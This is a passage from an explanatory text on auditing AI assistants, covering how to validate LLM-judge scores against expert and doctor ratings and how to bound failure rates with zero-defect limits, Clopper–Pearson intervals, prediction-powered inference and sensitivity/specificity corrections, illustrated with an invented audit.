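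Three psychiatrist co-authors wrote the user profiles and chose the 13 most important risks. One of them also scored a third of the conversations and agreed well with the judge model (0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement). This is useful evidence that the judge model applied the scoring scale as its designers intended, but weaker evidence that the scale is right, because the psychiatrist who scored the conversations also helped design the test.

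In a more independent check, 27 doctors from outside the team rated 375 exchanges, each consisting of one user message and the chatbot's reply. The doctors didn't know the chatbot, the type of user or the judge's score. The researchers verified the doctors' medical licences, but 17 of the 27 didn't give a specialty, and none of the other ten was a psychiatrist. The sample was spread evenly across the judge's ten score levels, so it included serious cases that a random sample might have missed. It therefore can't show how common those cases were.

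Two doctors who rated the same reply agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.41. The correlation between a doctor and the judge model was higher, at 0.49, but this doesn't show that the judge is a better clinician than the doctors. If each doctor's rating combines an opinion that all doctors share with an independent personal error, a judge that matched the shared opinion perfectly would have a correlation of √0.41, or 0.64, with a single doctor. The observed 0.49 implies a correlation of about 0.77 between the judge and the shared opinion, which is good but well short of perfect. These correlations would also be the same if the judge scored every reply two points too harshly.

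Comparing a judge with the average of several people's ratings makes it look even better, because averaging removes some of each person's errors. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* gives this as the likely reason its judge agreed with people more than they agreed with each other.

The doctors also rated how realistic the user's messages were. They gave an average of 4.15 out of 5 and called only 1% clearly artificial. However, people agree only weakly about realism, and experts might miss artificial wording because they know what patients say in a consultation, which may differ from what patients type to a chatbot. Experts may also see nothing odd in technical terms that few users would know.

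The way the researchers asked about realism also made artificial wording harder to notice. They asked the doctors whether they could imagine a real person sending the message, and the answer can be yes even if hardly anybody would send it. The doctors also saw the exchanges one at a time, in random order, with a median of 16 per session, so a phrase that the simulated user repeated in hundreds of conversations would have looked natural in each one. To catch artificial wording, auditors should show reviewers 20 prompts together and include some reviewers who resemble the product's users.

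### Dividing the work between people and models

In *AISPA*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used experts only for the last of three rounds. They audited 88 AI products by reading the standing instructions that developers give the underlying model, and did not test the products' answers. The instructions came from public collections of leaked or disclosed texts.

In the first round, a language model proposed passages that protected users or worked against them. Six trained annotators then screened these proposals, rejecting weak ones and adding passages the model had missed. Before starting, all six had labelled the same 20 passages and agreed 93.3% of the time. Each then worked alone on a different share of the material, so agreement was measured only on those 20 passages. Three experts reviewed the remaining passages and decided the final labels.

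The experts could label a passage as problematic only if all three agreed. Lin and colleagues chose this rule because a false accusation could damage a product's reputation. The final data had 2,346 protective labels and 74 problematic ones, and 34 of the 88 products had at least one problematic passage. Another 44 labels marked borderline cases, such as an instruction never to suggest ending a conversation.

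Requiring all three experts to agree reduces false accusations but causes more real problems to be missed. If each expert independently recognised 90% of the problems, all three would agree on only 73% of them. The experts in this audit met and decided together, so they may have missed fewer, but one persuasive member may have swayed the others. The count of 74 is best read as the number of clear cases.

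The Korean benchmark KLEAR uses unanimity for the opposite purpose. A question stays in the set only if every reviewer passes it on every criterion, and is otherwise sent back. This rule can reject good questions, but the designers can replace those more easily than a company can undo an accusation.

Asking people to screen a model's proposals saves time, but the reviewers may simply accept what the model proposes. Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, tested this with 71 students, most of whom had never audited an AI system. Each student looked for faults in a shopping assistant for 12 minutes without help and 12 minutes with help from other language models. In both sessions, students decided on their own how to continue each conversation. In the assisted session, models suggested test messages, pointed out possible faults and drafted reports, and students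 could change or reject any of these. Another model grouped the finished reports, and specialists in responsible AI decided which findings mattered.

With help, the average share of a student's messages that exposed a fault rose from 4.0% to 14.2%. But the students rarely corrected the models. One model flagged faults in 275 of 310 exchanges, and the students chose the same category of fault in 264 of those (96%) and the same severity in 222 (81%). They submitted 150 of 160 drafted reports unchanged. By the study's count, only 51 of the 310 messages exposed a fault, so many of the flags were probably false alarms that the students accepted.

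Experts with more time might have been more critical, but the result is a good reason not to show reviewers a verdict before they have formed their own. In the invented audit, models could suggest which answers to review and draft the explanations. The reviewers would see only the question, the answer and the label when deciding whether each answer contains the warning. The auditor would show them the judge model's verdict after they had saved their own.

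## What a review sample can and cannot bound

Suppose experts have reviewed a few hundred of the invented audit's 20,000 answers. From the defects they find, the auditor can estimate how many defects the unread answers contain and how far off the 12% could be. The estimate depends on how the auditor chose the answers for review, and it applies only to the set those answers came from.

### When reviewers find nothing wrong

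Reviewers check n items, chosen at random, and find no defects. The defect rate p in the whole set may still be above zero, because a small sample can easily miss a rare defect. Each item is sound with probability 1 − p, so the chance that all n are sound is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper limit is the value of p at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

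If the real defect rate were higher than this bound, a sample would contain no defects less than one time in 20. A common shortcut, the rule of three, approximates the bound as 3/n, where n is the sample size. For 200 items, the formula and the shortcut both give 1.5%.

Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VeRA*, used the exact limit to check maths problems made from templates. For each competition problem, a language model wrote a template with slots for numbers, a program to pick valid numbers and another to compute the answer. Six PhD-level auditors solved 220 of the filled-in problems without seeing the code and accepted them all. Eleven of these restated the original problem because the model had failed to produce a working template. For the other 209, which were new variants, the upper limit on the error rate is 1.4%.

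Some variants came in pairs that shared an answer program, so a bug in the program could spoil both. The researchers therefore also counted each of the 149 families of variants once, which raises the limit to 2.0%. The formula can use the number of families directly because it is a count of actual units, which an effective sample size is not.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that new variants of these problems can be used without human review. That seems reasonable for variants made in the same way, but the 2.0% limit doesn't apply to everything the system produces. When the language model made the problems harder, instead of only changing the numbers and wording, the auditors at first accepted 1,733 of 2,299, or 75.4%. The 24.6% they didn't accept is more than ten times the limit.

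In the invented audit, reviewers read all ten templates and find them sound. Since they have read every template in the audit, there is no sampling error about those ten. But the auditor may want to say that templates written in this way are generally sound, perhaps because a colleague plans to write more. If the auditor treats the ten as a random draw from the templates that could have been written, the upper limit is

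$$1 - 0.05^{1/10} \approx 26\%.$$

If all ten reviewed templates are sound, up to 26% of comparable templates could still be faulty, at 95% confidence. Bringing that limit below 5% would take 59 sound templates, and bringing it below 1% would take 299. Even 26% is optimistic, because the auditor chose the ten templates and may have rewritten the worst ones before anyone reviewed them.

The formula also holds only if reviewers notice every defect. If they notice only half, the limit doubles, so 200 clean items would support a limit of 3.0% instead of 1.5%. This is realistic, because a single reader in Tang and Qu's study found only about half of the doubtful labels.

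### Questions that don't suit the product

Filled prompts are more likely than templates to contain defects. Reviewers check 200 random items from the invented audit and find that 10 (5%) pair a question with an unsuitable product, such as asking how much drain cleaner to take. The auditor wants to know the failure rate among the valid items only.

If 5% of all the items are invalid, there are 1,000 invalid answers and 19,000 valid ones. The judge model flagged 2,400 answers in total, but the auditor doesn't know how many of the flags fell on invalid items. If the judge flagged all 1,000 invalid answers, only 1,400 flags are left for the valid ones, which is a rate of 7.4%. If it flagged none of them, all 2,400 flags belong to valid answers, and the rate is 12.6%. In general, if F is the flagged share of all answers and e is the invalid share, with e no larger than F, then

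$$\frac{F - e}{1 - e} \;\le\; F_{\text{valid}} \;\le\; \frac{F}{1 - e}.$$

The invalid items could thus be hiding a much lower failure rate, but not one that is much higher.

The 5% is itself an estimate from 200 items. When reviewers have found some defects, the exact upper limit is the rate at which they would find that many or fewer only 5% of the time. For 10 defects in 200 items, it is the value of p that solves

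$$\sum_{k=0}^{10} \binom{200}{k} p^k (1-p)^{200-k} = 0.05,$$

which is about 8.3%. Statisticians call this the Clopper–Pearson limit. With no defects, only the first term of the sum remains, and the equation becomes the one for a clean sample. Putting e = 8.3% into the bounds widens the range for valid items to between 4.0% and 13.1%.

The auditor can often narrow this range without new reviews by looking up the judge's verdicts on the ten invalid items. If the judge had flagged three of them, invalid items would account for about 1.5 of the 12 percentage points, and the rate among valid items would be 10.5/95, or 11.1%. Ten items are too few for a precise estimate. If most of the invalid prompts come from one template, it is better to check that template against all 400 products, drop the unsuitable pairs and recalculate the rate from the saved scores.

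### Subtracting the judge's average error

The calculations so far treat the judge model's scores as correct. To check those scores, experts grade a random 200 of the 20,000 answers without seeing how the judge scored them.

| | Experts find a failure | Experts find no failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags the answer | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| Judge doesn't flag it | 4 | 172 | 176 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

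The judge flagged 24 of these 200 answers, and the experts flagged 20. The judge's false alarms outnumbered the failures it missed by four, so it overstated the failure rate in this sample by 2 percentage points. Subtracting this from the judge's 12% failure rate for the whole audit gives a corrected rate of 10%.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed this subtraction into a general method for combining many machine predictions with a few trusted measurements. Survey statisticians already knew the version for averages as the difference estimator. If f is the judge's score for an answer and y the experts' score, the estimate is

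$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{20{,}000}\sum_{i=1}^{20{,}000} f_i \;-\; \frac{1}{200}\sum_{j=1}^{200} (f_j - y_j) = 0.12 - 0.02 = 0.10.$$

The uncertainty comes almost entirely from the second term. The difference f − y is 1 for the 8 false alarms, −1 for the 4 missed failures and 0 for the other 188 answers, so its variance is 0.0596. The judge's scores have a variance of 0.12 × 0.88 = 0.1056. The 95% interval therefore extends

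$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.0596}{200} + \frac{0.1056}{20{,}000}} \approx 0.034$$

either way, or 3.4 percentage points. (The formula treats the 200 answers as separate from the 20,000, which makes almost no difference when they are only 1% of the total.)

The corrected rate is therefore between 6.6% and 13.4%. This range includes the original 12%, so 200 answers aren't enough to establish that the judge flags too many. The experts' 200 scores alone would also give an estimate of 10%, but with a margin of 4.2 points either way. Adding the judge's scores narrows the interval about as much as having experts read another 100 answers would.

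The interval is valid even if the judge is inaccurate, as long as the auditor chooses the answers for expert review at random. A bad judge makes larger errors, which show up in the experts' sample and widen the interval. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tested this with a related method, in simulations where the judges were biased, made the same mistakes or failed together on about 8% of the cases. The results remained valid because they depended on the auditor's random selection and not on the judges' accuracy.

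A bad judge can still waste the experts' work. As *PPI++* (2023) points out, plain subtraction can give a wider interval than the experts' scores alone would. The paper's remedy is to give the judge's scores a weight, λ, which the auditor estimates from the data:

$$\hat{\theta}_\lambda = \bar{y}_{200} + \lambda\left(\bar{f}_{20{,}000} - \bar{f}_{200}\right)$$

The first term is the experts' average. The bracketed term corrects for a sample with unusually many or few flagged answers. Setting λ = 1 gives the plain subtraction, and λ = 0 leaves out the judge. For the invented audit, the best λ is about 0.64, which narrows the interval to 3.0 points either way. The estimate stays at 10% because the judge happened to flag 12% of both the sample and the whole audit.

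The scoring correction doesn't account for invalid prompts. If 5% of items are invalid, applying the earlier bounds to 10% instead of 12% gives a range of 5.3% to 10.5% before any sampling error. The auditor can avoid this range by asking the experts to record, for each of the 200 answers, whether the prompt is valid and whether the answer fails. The auditor can then calculate the failure rate among valid prompts directly from those records.

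### Using the judge's sensitivity and specificity

An older correction uses two separate measures of the judge's accuracy. *Sensitivity* is the share of real failures that the judge flags, which is 16 of 20, or 80%. *Specificity* is the share of sound answers that it leaves unflagged, which is 172 of 180, or 95.6%. Let θ be the true failure rate, q₁ the sensitivity and q₀ the specificity. The judge's flags consist of real failures that it catches and sound answers that it flags by mistake, so the flagged share is

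$$p = q_1\theta + (1 - q_0)(1 - \theta),$$

and solving for θ gives

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1} = \frac{0.12 + 0.956 - 1}{0.956 + 0.80 - 1} \approx 0.10.$$

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for judge models and give an interval that allows for error in both measures.

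The estimate is again 10%, but it is less precise.

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' 200 scores alone | 10% | ± 4.2 points |
| Subtracting the judge's average error | 10% | ± 3.4 points |
| The same with a tuned weight | 10% | ± 3.0 points |
| Sensitivity and specificity | 10% | ± 4.3 points |

The last interval is slightly wider than the first, so the judge's 20,000 scores did not improve precision. One reason is that the estimate of sensitivity rests on only 20 failures. Another is that the formula divides by q₀ + q₁ − 1, which is 0.76 here, and dividing by a number below 1 magnifies every error. The magnification increases as the judge gets closer to guessing, because the divisor approaches zero.

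Lee and colleagues found a similar result with seven judge models on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. With every judge, the corrected estimate was no more precise than the same number of human votes alone. It was more precise on an easier benchmark, where GPT-4.1 mini made fewer mistakes as the judge.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that in large samples the subtraction method is at least as precise as the older formula, provided the human-scored answers are a random sample of the whole. For yes-or-no scores, they found that no standard method beats the version with a tuned weight. They tested the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, using a random 10% as the human-scored sample. The judges were poor, and the older formula produced 90% intervals between 76 and 96 percentage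 points wide, too wide to be useful. The version with a tuned weight produced intervals 27 to 30 points wide.

Auditors with very few human scores may prefer a method that gives up some accuracy on average for more stable results. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that restricts the judge's error rates to a plausible range set by the human scores. In the paper's tests, a version that treats answers differently according to the judge's confidence reduced the average squared error by up to about 30%, with the largest reductions when human scores were scarce.

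### Reusing old reviews on a new assistant

The older formula has an advantage when the human-scored answers come from a different source than the answers being audited. Suppose the judge flags 9% of the answers from next year's version of the assistant, and the auditor wants to reuse this year's expert scores. Subtracting this year's average error of 2 points gives 7%. But the average error depends on how often the assistant fails. If the new version fails less often, the judge has fewer failures to miss and more sound answers to flag by mistake, so it overstates the failure rate by more. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity haven't changed, the older formula gives 6.0%, so 7% is one point too high. Lee and colleagues recommend the older formula for this reason.

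A judge's sensitivity and specificity often change from one assistant to another. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested two judge models on answers that two small language models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, gave to biology questions. Gemma was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but both judges were much worse at assessing its answers than Qwen's, and their raw scores put Gemma behind by 12.7 and 11.5 points. Correcting both models' scores with one shared estimate of sensitivity and specificity made the error larger, putting Gemma behind by 33.0 and 21.8 points. Both intervals excluded zero, so the wrong ranking looked well established.

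When Fiedler instead used separate human-scored samples for the two models and a tuned weight, Gemma came out ahead, but by 13 to 15 points rather than 4.8. No method worked well with judges this weak.

The judge in the invented audit is much better than that, but its accuracy could still change. Next year's assistant might word warnings in a new way that the judge doesn't recognise, and this year's expert scores wouldn't reveal the problem. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) recommends correcting a judge's scores only when the human-scored sample covers the system under test, and reporting a range of possible values otherwise. At 25 judgments an hour, two experts can both score 200 new answers in 16 hours of combined work, which is a small amount of work to avoid assuming that the judge's accuracy hasn't changed.

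Even within one audit, the judge may be more accurate on some answers than others. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to classify 65,704 pairs of points from different reviewers of scientific papers as similar or not similar. A check on 164 pairs gave a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%. The paper assumes that both stay constant across the full set, and lists this as a limitation. With a random sample, an auditor can correct the overall rate without this assumption, but needs it to correct the rate for a single template, because 200 answers spread over ten templates leave only about 20 for each.

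### Reviewing only the flagged answers

Experts may instead read all 2,400 flagged answers and no others. If they confirm two thirds of the flags, 1,600 answers are real failures, so at least 8% of the 20,000 answers fail. This lower bound has no sampling error because the experts read every flagged answer.

The upper bound on the failure rate is too high to be useful, because nobody has read the other 17,600 answers. If all of them were failures, the total would be 19,200, or 96%. The real rate is surely far lower, but the auditor needs evidence from the unflagged answers to rule out a rate of 15% or 20%.

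In the random sample, the experts found 4 failures among the 176 unflagged answers, or 2.3%. At that rate, the whole audit would contain 400 missed failures, which together with the 1,600 confirmed ones would make up 10% of all answers. The exact upper limit for 4 in 176 is 5.1% of the unflagged answers, or 4.5% of all answers. Adding the 8% confirmed as failures lowers the upper limit on the overall failure rate from 96% to 12.5%.

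*Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) reports a small check for false alarms and missed errors by a judge model. The researchers had introduced false claims and labeled each answer by whether it repeated them. They reviewed 25 apparent false alarms, in which the judge flagged an answer labeled as avoiding the false claim. Of these, 22 contained a different error, two had the wrong label and one was unclear. They also reviewed 31 answers that the judge had not flagged and that were labeled as avoiding the false claim, and found no missed errors. By the rule of three, the upper limits are about 12% for real false alarms in the first group and 10% for missed errors in the second. If the unclear case was a real false alarm, the exact limit for the first group would be about 18%. These limits hold only if the reviewed answers were drawn at random from their groups.

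Auditors have options besides reading flags and drawing a simple random sample. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) warns that reviewing mostly the answers a model is unsure about, a habit similar to reading flags, can under-represent errors among the confident ones. It proposes sorting the answers into groups by confidence, sampling from each group and weighting the results by group size.

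The same approach works with flags. The experts could split the same 200 reviews between 60 random flagged answers and 140 random unflagged ones, and the auditor would weight the two failure rates by 12% and 88%. If the rates were the same as before, the interval would be about 2.6 points either way. Most of the reviews go to unflagged answers, even though few of those answers fail, because an error of one percentage point in that group's failure rate changes the estimated number of failures by 176, compared with 24 for the flagged group.

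### Why hand-picked answers don't give a rate

Weighting works only if the auditor knows each answer's chance of selection. If the auditor scrolls through the answers, picks 20 that look alarming, and experts confirm that 18 are failures, the 90% confirmation rate measures how well the auditor spots failures. The rate would be about the same whether the assistant failed in 1% of its answers or 30%, because either way there would be plenty of alarming answers to pick from.

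The 18 confirmed failures mean that at least 0.09% of the 20,000 answers fail. They may also be the most useful part of the audit for the company. If an auditor hand-picks 200 answers that look typical and experts find no defects, the 1.5% limit on the failure rate doesn't apply, because the unusual answers had no chance of being selected.

### What the sample never included

All these limits apply only to the audit's own items or to items produced the same way. Even if experts read all 20,000 answers and made no mistakes, two larger uncertainties would remain.

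The 12% estimate for similar questions has two sources of error. Variation among the ten templates gives it an interval of 6.6 points either way, and scoring error contributes 3.4 points. If the two are independent, they combine to about 7.4 points. Expert review makes each template's score more accurate but doesn't add templates, so even a perfect review of every answer would only reduce the uncertainty to about 6.6 points. Thirty more templates with new questions would help much more, especially if other people write them and so avoid repeating the auditor's blind spots.

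A review sample cannot bound the failure rate on requests that the audit never contained. In the earlier example, these requests left a range of 40 percentage points for the failure rate in real use. A reviewer may notice that the audit has no prompt about cleaning a whole bathroom, but has no answer to judge. Without further assumptions, only a sample of real requests, like the 100 in that example, can narrow the range.

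The table lists what each review design can establish in the invented audit. The last two rows require new prompts.

| Error source | Review design | Resulting bound | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty templates | Read all ten and find none faulty | At most 26% of comparable unwritten templates are faulty | The auditor didn't choose the ten at random |
| Questions that don't suit the product | Check 200 random items and find 10 invalid | Failure rate among valid items of 7.4% to 12.6%, or 4.0% to 13.1% at the upper limit for invalid items | How many invalid items the judge flagged, and whether it was right |
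| Wrong scores | Experts score 200 random answers | 10% ± 3.4 points | Experts' own mistakes, and answers from other assistants |
| False alarms | Experts read all 2,400 flagged answers | At least 8% fail | Missed failures, which could take the rate to 96% |
| Missed failures | Experts also read 176 random unflagged answers and find 4 failures | At most 12.5% fail | Experts' own mistakes |
| Any serious fault | Experts read hand-picked answers | The fault exists | How common it is |
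| Spread among templates | Write 30 new templates and review them too | Interval for similar questions narrows from ± 6.6 to about ± 3.0 points | Questions unlike any the auditors would write |
| Requests that fit no template | Draw 100 real ones and score the answers | The 40-point range shrinks to about 7 points | Requests missing from the log |
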